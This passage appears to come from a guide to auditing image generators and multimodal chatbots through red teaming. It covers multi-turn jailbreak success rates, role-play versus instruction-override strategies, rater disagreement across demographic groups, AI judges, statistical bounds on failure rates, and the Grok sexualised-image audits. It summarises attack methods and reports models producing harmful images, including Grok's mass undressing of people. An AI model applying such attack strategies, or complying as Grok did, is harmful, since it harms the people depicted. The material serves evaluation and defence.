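The first round appears to have had no participants from Africa, so the organisers focused the second on sub-Saharan Africa, with events in Ghana and Nigeria. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that 83 of the second round's 111 participants came from the region, representing 14 countries, and that the round added about 3,000 examples. But only 127 of 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used African languages, even though one of the themed challenges was to write prompts in native languages. An auditor who wants a language tested should therefore recruit people who speak it and also assign sessions to it.

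### Assigned targets

Assigning targets to participants prevents some of the gaps that arise when they choose their own. For example, Nibbler's participants labelled only 36 submissions as hate or harassment, and templates like STAR's would have ensured more attempts.

Assignments can also be too narrow. *Organization Matters*, based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work, describes a social media company where four people each monitored part of a keyword list. One of them said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. Another interviewee wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. This kind of test can't detect a harmful answer that contains none of the listed terms.

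A good compromise is to assign targets in most sessions and leave some sessions free. In the plan for 40 testers, the 16 people in the language comparison need assigned targets throughout. The other 20 who write prompts could explore freely every third session, which would produce 1,200 free attempts. The auditor should report those attempts separately so that repeats of an easy success don't distort the failure rate.

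### One attempt or several

A tester whose first request fails can give up, reword it or continue the conversation. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used automated attacks to compare these approaches on six language models that accept images, four of which also accept audio and video. When the researchers made 200 harmful requests once each, directly and in text, the models fully complied with 3.1% on average.

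In the other tests, an attacking model had up to ten turns to get each harmful answer. It succeeded in an average of 75% of runs across the six models when it rewrote the request after each failure and started a new conversation. It succeeded in 29% when it escalated gradually within one conversation, and in 27% when it applied pressure from the first message.

Some of the increase may come from trying more often. Ten independent attempts with a 3.1% chance each would succeed at least once 27% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Auditors should still report whether a success rate is for single requests or for runs of several. Run length also matters, because gradual escalation produced new successes fairly steadily up to the tenth turn. A three-turn limit would have missed most of them.

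Wang and colleagues also tried switching between media from turn to turn, for example from text to speech, but this did not reliably help. Of 24 comparisons, 18 showed no clear difference, and using text throughout worked better in the other six. The pictures and recordings only conveyed the attacker's words, so the result may not apply to photographs or other sounds.

In an image editor, a series of small edits takes much longer than a single request, so the auditor might set aside some sessions for three long attempts instead of 15 short ones.

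### Does adding a picture make failure more likely?

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, tested whether chatbots that accept pictures are easier to attack with a picture than with words alone. Their 26 experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. One prompt in each pair included a picture, and the other used the same strategy to make an equivalent request in words alone. In 211 pairs the picture was harmless and the accompanying text harmful, in 63 the picture was harmful and the text harmless, and in 89 the picture contained the harmful text.

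The researchers sent each prompt once to four models. Seventeen raters then judged how harmful the answers were, without knowing which model had answered or whether the prompt included a picture. Ford, Van Doren and Dix later repeated the test with the same prompts on the models' successors (*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). The table gives the attack success rates.

| Models, older and newer | Older, with picture | Older, text only | Newer, with picture | Newer, text only |
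|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 8% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 61% | 64% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 45% | 32% | 35% | 34% |

Across the four older models, attacks succeeded 31% of the time with pictures and 35% without. The researchers were surprised that adding a picture did not make failure more likely on average. But that difference comes from GPT-4o. The other three models average 38% with pictures and 37% without, and Qwen VL Plus was clearly easier to attack with pictures. Among the newer models, only Pixtral Large still shows a sizeable gap. An auditor can't predict from these results which kind of attack will work better on a new model, so an audit needs to test both.

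Low success rates with pictures can also be misleading. When the text version of a prompt names a person and the picture version only shows them, a model that doesn't recognise the face can't reveal anything about them, so it seems safer only because it understood less. Better recognition might explain why the success rate for pictures rose so much between GPT-4o and GPT-5. But Ford and colleagues also found that GPT-5 refused far fewer requests outright, so the cause is unclear.

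The testers' strategies mattered more than whether the harmful text was inside the picture or alongside it. Van Doren and Ford estimated a 29% success rate for asking the model to play a role, compared with 5% for telling it to ignore its instructions. These estimates, like the rates in the table, come from single requests in American English with still images. They cover chatbots' answers, so they are weak evidence of what an image generator would draw.

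### What to record

A developer can easily dismiss a failure that nobody can reproduce. The platform built by Wang and colleagues stores each attack's settings, every turn, pictures, sounds, judgements and timing together, so researchers can reopen the attack later without rerunning it. It also shows how many attacks they excluded from each result. An auditor of an image product needs a similar record.

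| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, uploaded files and all earlier turns | The failure may depend on one word or an earlier edit |
| Time, settings, and versions of the model and filters | The developer may change the product during the audit |
| Seed, where the product shows it | It may allow someone to recreate the picture |
| Every output, refusal and error message | Nobody can calculate a failure rate from failures alone |
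| Tester's code, language and assigned target | The auditor can compare conditions and spot testers who dominate the results |
| Tester's severity label and reason | Raters may not see the problem without an explanation |

The seed is a number that determines the random noise from which an image model starts. The same prompt, seed, settings and version will usually produce the same picture. Many commercial products hide the seed, so the auditor has to repeat the prompt. If the prompt produces a failure 10% of the time, the auditor needs 22 repeats for a 90% chance of seeing it again. A developer who tries the prompt once and gets a harmless picture has therefore learned very little about whether the failure can recur.

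Saving everything automatically creates a legal problem if the system produces an illegal picture. The auditor and the lawyer need to decide in advance how to stop the software from copying such a picture to backups or sending it to raters.

Testers should label each output straight away, using a short scale such as harmless, mild, serious or urgent. The session leader can then deal with urgent cases the same day and leave the final judgement to the raters. The tester's label is worth keeping even if the raters reject it. Nibbler's participants labelled 407 submissions as stereotypes, but a majority of the five raters agreed on only three. In the African round, some participants thought a picture of a cat's eye might be unsafe because of local associations between cats and witchcraft. A rater from elsewhere would probably have needed the participant's explanation to see the concern.

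### Debriefing and testers' welfare

A session should end with a paid conversation about what testers noticed, what they would try next, and whether they want to change which material they see. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* usually had much less support. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological help, and one tester said staff were responsible for their own mental health. The strain was particularly severe for people who worked with images and video, especially those who had to label violent or pornographic material.

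One tester said her company had gradually moved testing of AI pornography from men to women. Men who found the work distressing moved to other tasks or left, while managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to quit. She was one of only two women interviewed, so her account doesn't show how common this is. Auditors can check whether this happens in their own teams by recording who sees which material.

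The interviews also show how little power testers can have. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Two testers described pressure to let the defenders win. In one of these cases, managers ordered the team to stop its attacks after it found a basic design flaw in weather forecasting software. Both testers worked for outside firms, so a company can't remove this pressure just by hiring outsiders. An audit contract should let the client stop a session only for a stated legal or safety reason, and the auditor should report each stoppage.

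Adversarial Nibbler used safeguards that other exercises could copy. Its rating software blurred every picture until the rater chose to reveal it. Participants on the same platform normally check one another's work, but the organisers thought it would be unethical to require this of volunteers, so they hired 14 professional raters with training and access to specialised support. The organisers also advised participants on handling traumatic images and encouraged them to stop if they became uncomfortable.

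Quaye and colleagues did not measure whether blurring reduced distress, but it takes little effort, and both testers and raters could use it. For video, the software could first show a few small greyscale stills with the sound off, which will often be enough to identify a problem. The auditor should also mix harsh material with milder tasks and let testers swap tasks without explaining why.

### People and automated testing

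Automated testing could spare people some of this exposure. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *ART* that public competitions are expensive and make it hard to protect participants' welfare. In their system, one model writes harmless-looking prompts, another examines the resulting pictures and suggests changes, and a group of classifiers evaluates the results. The system succeeded in 56% to 63% of attempts on three open image models.

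A combined approach uses language models to expand a set of prompts written by people. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 of the 6,105 prompts that Adversarial Nibbler had collected by its fourth round, with equal numbers for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They also identified seven attack strategies from participants' descriptions. Four language models each wrote five variations of every prompt for every strategy, and a program kept the four most dissimilar of each 20. This should have produced 28 new prompts from each original, or 28,000 in total, but the models refused to write some of the most sensitive ones, leaving 27,650. The process took about 12 hours of computing, while collecting the originals took months.

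The new prompts mentioned 535 places, up from 58. To measure how evenly the prompts covered them, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of mentions that refer to place *i*. Entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48, equivalent to going from 39 equally common places to 179. Some of this increase comes from having far more prompts. But in a separate test, language models given no human examples wrote 1,050 prompts that mentioned 130 places, so they added variety even in a set of similar size. Since one of the seven strategies was to replace one place with another, a longer list of places was almost inevitable, and it doesn't show that the new prompts revealed more kinds of fault.

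The effect on success rates is harder to interpret. Three automatic classifiers judged the pictures, and their results moved in different directions.

| Classifier | Pictures flagged, human prompts | Pictures flagged, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, which detects nudity | 41% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 15% | 36% |
| Q16, which covers a wider range of harms | 18% | 12% |

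Two average rates fell and one more than doubled, though the researchers describe them as comparable. The comparison is also biased against the expanded prompts, because the figures for those prompts include every picture, while the human prompts came with pictures that participants had selected as harmful, often from a dozen. The rise on Stable Diffusion's filter is also doubtful because many of the flags may be false alarms. The filter looks for sexual content, yet it flagged 41% of the pictures from prompts about bias and 40% of those from sexual prompts.

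People would have to look at the pictures to settle this, and there were more than 138,000. At five minutes each, the time Nibbler's raters took per submission, one person would need about 11,500 hours. A random sample would take much less time. *FERRET* (2026), a paper on automated attacks that combine words and pictures over several turns, includes such a check. People labelled 1,000 examples and judged 27.4% of the attacks successful, in line with the automatic results. On single-turn examples the rate was 6%, compared with 4.8% for an older method.

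In *Organization Matters*, 11 of 15 professional testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or poorly suited to their work. One did use ChatGPT to rewrite false stories into many versions, because convincing examples were scarce. *From Seed to Harvest* describes a similar method, in which people supply the ideas and models generate many versions of them.

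An auditor could divide the work in the same way. Testers explore first, and once a person has confirmed a fault, a model writes prompt variations to test how far the fault extends. If the sessions reveal 50 faults, 28 variations of each would make 1,400 prompts, and people could check a random sample of the results. Where the model refuses to write variations, people should write some themselves, because those cases are likely to involve the most serious harms. Automated tests of sexual content need the same legal clearance as sessions with people, because the software could produce and store illegal pictures before anyone sees them.

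## Judging whether an output is harmful

Suppose testers ask an image generator for a man with dwarfism at work, and it draws him as a court jester. Of 30 raters, eight of the ten who have dwarfism call the picture harmful, as do four of the other 20. Only 12 of the 30 call it harmful, so a majority vote labels it safe, although most of the raters with dwarfism disagree.

This split is unlikely to be due to chance. If having dwarfism made no difference to people's votes, those ten raters would cast at least eight of the 12 votes only about 0.3% of the time. An auditor who checks 1,000 such pictures would still find about three splits this lopsided by chance, so a second panel should check any that matter.

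Recruiting more raters from the general public would make a panel less likely to call the picture harmful. Even if one in ten raters had dwarfism, a panel of five would call it harmful only about 11% of the time, and a panel of 50 almost never would. A panel of five raters with dwarfism would do so 94% of the time.

### Facts, offence and policy

Raters who vote differently may disagree about the facts, about whether the picture is offensive, or about what the rules forbid. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) gives an example in which raters may not know the same facts. People in five countries were shown a meme about arriving "just in time" for New Year in Cologne, and only in Germany did most raters call it hate speech. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, which set off a dispute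 over refugees. A rater who has never heard of this can't recognise the insult.

Raters disagree about offence when they know the same facts but react differently, and about policy when they can't tell whether a rule applies. For example, it may be unclear whether a rule against racist caricatures covers a museum poster that reproduces one to condemn it.

Bui and colleagues' study suggests how common some of these disagreements are. At least five native speakers from each country rated each of 300 memes in their own language. American and Indian verdicts matched on only 67% of the memes, so the researchers asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain the differences. The seven attributed 53.6% of them to social norms and sensitivity about minorities, which are mostly matters of offence. They attributed another 31% to history, politics or stereotypes unknown in one of the countries,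 and better information might have resolved some of these. Language errors accounted for 5.2%, and the rest were ambiguous.

Nationality explained only part of the disagreement. Verdicts from two countries matched 74% of the time on average, compared with 79% for two groups of raters drawn at random from all five countries. Even the random groups therefore disagreed on about a fifth of the memes.

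Clearer rules can reduce disagreement about policy. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to write guidelines for pictures of people with dwarfism and of people who are blind or have low vision. Each set lists six harms, such as drawing adults with dwarfism as children or putting blindfolds on blind people. When experts applied the guidelines to 100 pictures, their agreement was 0.97 for dwarfism and 0.65 for blindness, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. High agreement shows that a rule is clear but doesn't establish that it is good.

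An auditor should ask raters for a reason with each vote, because the right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If some raters lacked a fact, the auditor can supply it and ask everyone to vote again. If a rule is unclear, whoever wrote it should clarify it before raters continue. If raters disagree about whether an output is offensive, the auditor should keep that disagreement in the results and break it down by group.

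### A thousand pictures and 30 groups

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings of about 1,000 generated images by 630 people. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presented the DIVE dataset, which has 637 raters. The two papers report the same average scores and agreement figures because they draw on the same ratings, so the 2025 paper adds new analysis but doesn't independently confirm the earlier results.

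The raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. They were split roughly equally among 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Each rater saw about 50 pictures with their prompts and gave each one two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found the picture and one for how harmful they thought others would find it.

The pictures came from Adversarial Nibbler, where five trained raters had already judged each one against a safety policy. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured disputed pictures, so an ordinary sample would probably divide people less. For 366 of the pictures, the participants who submitted them had called them unsafe but none of the trained raters had. All five raters had agreed that a picture was unsafe in only 55 cases.

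The researchers measured agreement with inter-rater reliability, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Across all raters it was only 0.24. They also calculated a group association index for each group by dividing the agreement among its members by the agreement between its members and everyone else. An index above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

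The index was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.29 for Black millennials and 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z (aged 18 to 27). Only these three results remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups they had tested. Even among the Black Generation Z raters, reliability was just 0.33, compared with 0.24 between them and raters outside the group. Members of real groups therefore agree with each other much less than the ten raters in the jester example did.

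Differences in severity were also modest. When judging harm to themselves, women gave an average score of 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77, with the other three ethnic groups in between. The researchers also estimated the probability that a rater from one group would give a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.55 for women against men, 0.57 for Black against white raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z against people aged 44 and over.

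When raters judged harm to others, the gaps narrowed to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black versus white raters. An auditor who asks only whether a picture might harm "people" will therefore see smaller differences between groups.

Raters disagreed more about bias than about sexual or violent content. The diverse raters often saw harmful stereotypes in pictures that the trained raters had passed. When judging violence, they sometimes saw no harm in pictures that the trained raters had called unsafe. Overall, about a quarter of the pictures were safe according to most of the trained raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters.

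Rastogi and colleagues tested how often the choice of panel would change a verdict. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then compared each average with a cut-off. Of the 450 bias pictures, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each consistently flagged 24 to 28 that panels from outside their group passed. That is about 6% of a set chosen to be contentious. These pictures would make little difference to an overall failure rate, but they may include most of what a particular group objects to.

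### Choosing a decision rule

The auditor needs a rule for turning ratings into verdicts. In the table below, a false alarm is a picture that the rule classifies as harmful but that does not meet the audit's written definition, applied with full information. A missed harm is a picture that meets the definition but that the rule classifies as harmless. The severity rule example assumes that the eight objectors with dwarfism each rate the jester picture 3 out of 4, the other four objectors rate it 1, and everyone else rates it 0.

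| Rule | Verdict on the jester | False alarms | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | Safe (40% object) | Few | Harms that mainly a small group recognises |
| Majority of the most affected group | Harmful (80% object) | Some, especially if few members vote | Harms to groups the auditor did not include |
| Any group in which at least 70% object | Harmful | Many, if there are many small groups | Harms that divide every group |
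| Average severity of at least 1 | Safe (average 0.93) | Pictures that many people mildly dislike | Serious harm to a small group, diluted by other raters' zeros |
| Report the whole distribution | No verdict: 8 of 10 and 4 of 20 object | None, but readers can exaggerate the harm | None, but readers can play it down |

The any-group rule, which flags a picture if enough raters in any one group object, can flag many harmless pictures by chance. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmless picture, and 30 groups of five people vote. If a simple majority in one group is enough, the rule will flag 83% of harmless pictures. With ten people per group and at least seven objections required, it will flag under 3%. But that takes 300 ratings per picture, and the rule would miss 62% of the pictures that 60% of one group consider harmful.

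Severity scores help separate a sexual picture of a real person from a mild caricature, but averaging them can still hide a minority's view. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the jester's score from 0.93 to 1.3 and reverse the verdict.

Groups also use the scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) analysed the same image ratings to see whether each step up the scale meant that trained raters were more likely to have called the picture unsafe. The link was weakest among Latinx and East Asian raters. When ratings were compared with those of the rest of the crowd instead, the link was weakest among Black raters. An auditor who discards people for disagreeing with the crowd could therefore remove the judgements that a diverse panel is meant to capture. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude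 groups.

The auditor should choose a rule for judging each type of harm before testing starts. A majority vote among trained raters is usually enough for nudity or gore. For stereotypes, a majority vote among at least ten members of the group shown is better. STAR found that in-group raters reported more hate speech, which gives some support for this. The report should always include the votes by group so that readers can apply a different rule.

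To reduce the cost of collecting ten ratings per picture, the auditor can work in two stages. Two members of the group look at each picture, and eight more rate it only if either of the first two objects. If the chance of objecting to a harmless picture is again 20%, 1,000 harmless pictures need about 4,900 ratings instead of 10,000. If 80% of the group would object to a picture, the first two will both miss it only 4% of the time.

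### Would every group get a veto?

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected more than 26,000 examples of failures from participants in Ghana, Nigeria and India. They found complaints that standard safety categories do not cover, including some about pictures that violated religious norms or ignored local customs. Some of these pictures might offend one community but be acceptable to others, so critics can object that group-based rules let any group veto whatever it dislikes.

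The auditor can limit a group's power by asking whether a picture demeans the people it shows. Some religious viewers may dislike a picture of two men getting married, but the picture shows gay men, so gay men's votes would decide under the most-affected-group rule. Requiring objectors to name the written guideline a picture breaks also helps separate complaints about stereotypes from simple dislike.

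Judging harm is harder when the people shown belong to the group that objects. One prompt in the DIVE set was "muslim drinking". Some Muslims might find the picture insulting, while others drink and would see nothing wrong with it. The auditor should report the split within the group rather than let the most vocal members decide. Xu and colleagues had two disability organisations help refine their guidelines, but they leave open who should have the authority to change such rules.

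A finding of harm doesn't have to lead to a ban. A developer can stop its generator from putting blindfolds on blind people by default and still let it draw one when a user asks. Xu and colleagues' guidelines count leaving out people with dwarfism as a harm, so refusing to draw them would also be harmful under those guidelines.

The objection is much stronger when a developer plans to turn the ratings directly into a filter, because ten raters could then decide what millions of people may create. Before doing so, the developer should consult more widely and measure how many acceptable pictures the filter would block.

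### Models as raters

Automated tests can produce far more pictures than people can look at, so auditors often use a model to rate them. They check the model by having people label a sample and comparing those labels with the model's. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, describes sensible precautions: the human raters work independently, see the pictures in random order, and don't know which generator made them or how the model rated them.

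The choice of automated rater affects how closely the results match human judgment. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images and found agreement of 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2%. The human labels came from two people who discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label for each image. The best classifier therefore agreed closely with those two people, but another group might have labeled the images differently.

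Experts in Xu and colleagues' study judged 2,400 pictures and found that 32.2% of those about blindness and 37.5% of those about dwarfism broke the guidelines. But LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, two models that specialise in detecting unsafe images, had passed every picture.

Giving general-purpose models the guidelines often didn't help. The scores here are F1 scores, which are high only if a model catches most of the harmful pictures and raises few false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.32 for blindness and about 0.37 for dwarfism, while GPT-5 scored 0.00 for both. Breaking the guidelines into specific yes-or-no questions worked better, and GPT-4o reached 0.78 for dwarfism this way. For blindness, no model scored above 0.50 with any method that left the model unchanged. Newer models may do better, so auditors should repeat the check on the model they plan to use.

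Instructing a model to answer as a member of a group is a poor substitute for asking the group. When Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model on the DIVE pictures, the rank correlation between its scores and people's scores rose only from 0.024 to about 0.23, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. That gain may have had little to do with demographics, because the new prompt, unlike the original, also explained which end of the scale meant "unsafe".

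Models may also favour one country's views. Bui and colleagues tested five models in 50 combinations of model, language and input type, and in 42 of them the verdicts were closest to those of American raters. Writing the instructions in another country's language did not remove this tendency, and doing so can cause false alarms. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini, when prompted in a meme's language, tended to flag slang and aggressive words even in harmless jokes. Translating the captions beforehand made detection worse.

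Raters normally have to choose one answer even when they consider both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable. Models and people resolve that doubt differently, so forced answers can make the wrong model look best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on 11 rating tasks without images. In the worst cases, the model chosen using forced answers performed 30% worse than the one chosen by letting raters select every reasonable answer.

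*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of software. Models sometimes appeared to beat people on disputed items, but the comparison was unfair because it measured models against the panel's combined verdict and people against one another's individual votes. The researchers instead compared each person with the combined verdict of the others. Much of the models' apparent advantage then disappeared, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

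An auditor of an image system can use the same method, separately for each harm and each group of raters. The model is an acceptable stand-in for a group if it matches the group's verdict about as well as a member of the group does. Running the model without the picture, as *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) does, is another useful check. If the model's verdicts are just as accurate, they probably depend on the words alone.

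A model may pass this check for some harms and fail it for others. In the DIVE comparison, LlavaGuard missed a larger share of the harm that diverse raters saw in pictures from the bias category than in sexual or violent ones. An auditor could use such a model to screen for sexual content, then correct the failure rate for the model's known errors. People from the groups shown could judge the stereotypes.

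## Working out what the results show

Judged outputs can support three findings: that a failure exists, how often attackers can cause it, and how often it happens in ordinary use. One confirmed example is enough to show that a failure exists. The other two are rates, and an auditor can't calculate one from the other without more information.

### Existence, attack rate and everyday rate

OpenAI's 1.09% for Images 2.5 is a rate under attack. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, an auditor also needs to know how often customers send such prompts:

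everyday rate = Σᵢ (share of requests of type *i* × failure rate for type *i*)

If one request in 10,000 resembles OpenAI's prompts and no other request ever fails, about one request in 917,000 results in a forbidden picture. If one request in 100 resembles them, about one in 9,200 does. The shares of one in 10,000 and one in 100 are invented, and the real share could come only from the developer's logs.

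A low everyday rate can also hide a high attack rate. If one request in a million asks an image editor to undress a colleague and the editor always complies, the everyday rate is one in a million but the attack rate is 100%.

Failures that testers went looking for are a particularly poor guide to how often failures occur in everyday use. Anthropic gives this warning about frequency estimates from its own tests of language models, because testers were searching for interesting failures and often tailored the search to particular models. Results also depend on how questions are worded. *RealityTest* (2026), a multimodal test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, found that phrasing explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model. A narrow set of prompts may therefore predict little about what real users will see.

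Developers also compare attack success rates to argue that a new version is safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that the rates must estimate things worth comparing and that each must measure its target accurately. They liken failing the first condition to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

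Comparing attack success rates between image generators can mislead when they draw different numbers of pictures per prompt. Suppose an old generator draws four pictures per prompt, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being harmful, and testers count an attack as successful if any of the four is harmful. The attack success rate is about 2%. If the new version draws one picture with a 1% chance of being harmful, the reported rate falls by half even though each picture is twice as likely to be harmful.

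Two systems can also have the same average success rate for attacks and pose different risks. If one prompt in ten always works and the rest never do, an attacker who tries each prompt ten times succeeds with 10% of them. If every prompt works a tenth of the time, the same attacker succeeds with about 65%. In a text-only experiment with 100 malicious prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that adjusting a setting that controls randomness greatly changed how success was spread across prompts, but mostly didn't change the average for single attempts.

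### What a clean test rules out

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 attempts with no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts with no failures, or 15,000 hours at three minutes each. The plan for 40 testers has 6,480 attempts, which would rule out rates above about 1 in 2,160 if none failed. Each of the three language conditions has only 960 attempts, which would rule out rates above about 1 in 320 if none failed.

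The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers send ten prompts 30 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as ten independent ones. The upper bound on the share of prompts that fail is then 26%, not 1%.

Raters also have to recognise the failures. If raters catch only a fifth of failures, 300 attempts with none reported rule out only failure rates above 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of text-only agents that handle transactions, found that an AI judge recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. The judge reported no faults in one set of conversations. The study concludes that such a result can't set an upper limit on the true fault rate without separate human checks, because nobody knows how many faults the judge missed.

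Auditors may be able to study rare failures with fewer queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a particular bad behaviour. The highest probability they found grew predictably as they added queries, so they could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. An auditor of an image generator could try the same approach by repeating each prompt many times, but would have to show that the forecasts hold for images, because the evidence so far comes from language models.

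### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two teams that test the same system separately can estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 60 faults, the second finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's faults. If it found a third of all faults, its 50 imply a total of 150:

N = (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

The teams have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different faults, so about 60 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 110 to 190 for the total.

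The estimate comes out too low when the teams think alike. Suppose the system has 300 faults, but both teams would think to look for only the same 100. If they independently find 60 and 50 of those, they will have about 30 in common, and the formula will give a total of 100, missing the other 200. This is a practical reason to use teams with different backgrounds, although they must still test the same uses of the system. If one team tests in Hindi and the other in Korean, they may find few of the same faults, which would make the estimate far too high.

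*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues against using the method in automated software testing because analysts often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the two searches are not independent. Image audits have both problems. One team might report that a generator draws a man with dwarfism as a court jester, and another that it draws him as a circus clown. Counting these as one fault increases the overlap between the teams' lists and lowers the estimate. The auditor should write the rule for merging faults before comparing the lists, then report how much the estimate changes under a stricter rule.

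The system must also stay the same until both teams have finished. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of this method for software, in which reviewers leave the faults they find unfixed to see whether a second team finds them too. It also describes planting faults to measure how many the testers catch. In an audit of an image generator, the developer could secretly switch off one filter in the test version. If neither team notices, their failure to find that kind of harm is weak evidence that the normal version doesn't produce it.

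Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to see. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing, including ways to estimate the chance that another test will reveal something new. A standard estimate is the number of faults seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. If 1,200 free attempts reveal 30 faults that each appear once, the next attempt has about a 2.5% chance of finding a new one. This helps an auditor decide whether further testing is worthwhile, but the estimate applies only if testers keep searching in the same way.

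### The Grok audits of January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok with requests to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could study what it produced in ordinary use without the company's help and without requesting pictures that might be illegal to make.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The researchers classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. They found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000.

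The definition of "sexualised" covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. An AI model sorted the pictures, with an F1 score of 95%. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

Because the sample was random, the uncertainty from sampling is easy to calculate. For the images of children,

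0.505% ± 1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) = 0.505% ± 0.098%

Applied to the 4.6 million images, this gives a 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. For all sexualised images, the estimate is 3 million, with a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way.

Errors by the classifier matter far more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution because an AI tool had judged the pictures, and the F1 score gives a rough idea of how much is needed. The score combines false alarms and missed images without showing how many of each there were. The true share would be about 59% if all the errors were false alarms and about 72% if all were missed images. The total could therefore be between 2.7 million and 3.3 million, assuming the classifier did as well on this sample as it did in the researchers' tests.

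#### False alarms in a search for rare images

As in the screening of adaptors, even a small false-positive rate matters when the target is rare. If a sample of 20,000 pictures contains 100 sexualised images of children, a classifier that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 19,900 will flag about 200 pictures, and half of the flags will be false.

Analysts can correct for such errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

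true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful pictures that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless pictures that it passes. Suppose a classifier with perfect sensitivity and 99.5% specificity had flagged the 101 images of children, and nobody had checked them. After correcting for harmless pictures flagged by mistake, the rate would be about 0.005%, and the estimate for all of X would fall from 23,000 to about 230.

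People at the Center for Countering Digital Hate reviewed the images flagged by an AI-assisted search to confirm that each person was clearly under 18. Their review removed images flagged by mistake but couldn't recover any that the search had missed. If the search missed a fifth of all such images, the real total would be about 29,000.

Auditors who can't review every flag need a large set of harmless pictures to measure specificity. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 371 harmless pictures, its false-positive rate could still be 0.8%, by the same 3/n rule. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) shows the same problem in a Santa Clara survey, where 1.5% of people tested positive but researchers had checked the test's specificity on only 371 samples. Once the analysis allowed for the uncertainty about specificity, most of the confidence intervals for prevalence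 included zero.

#### Why three audits got three answers

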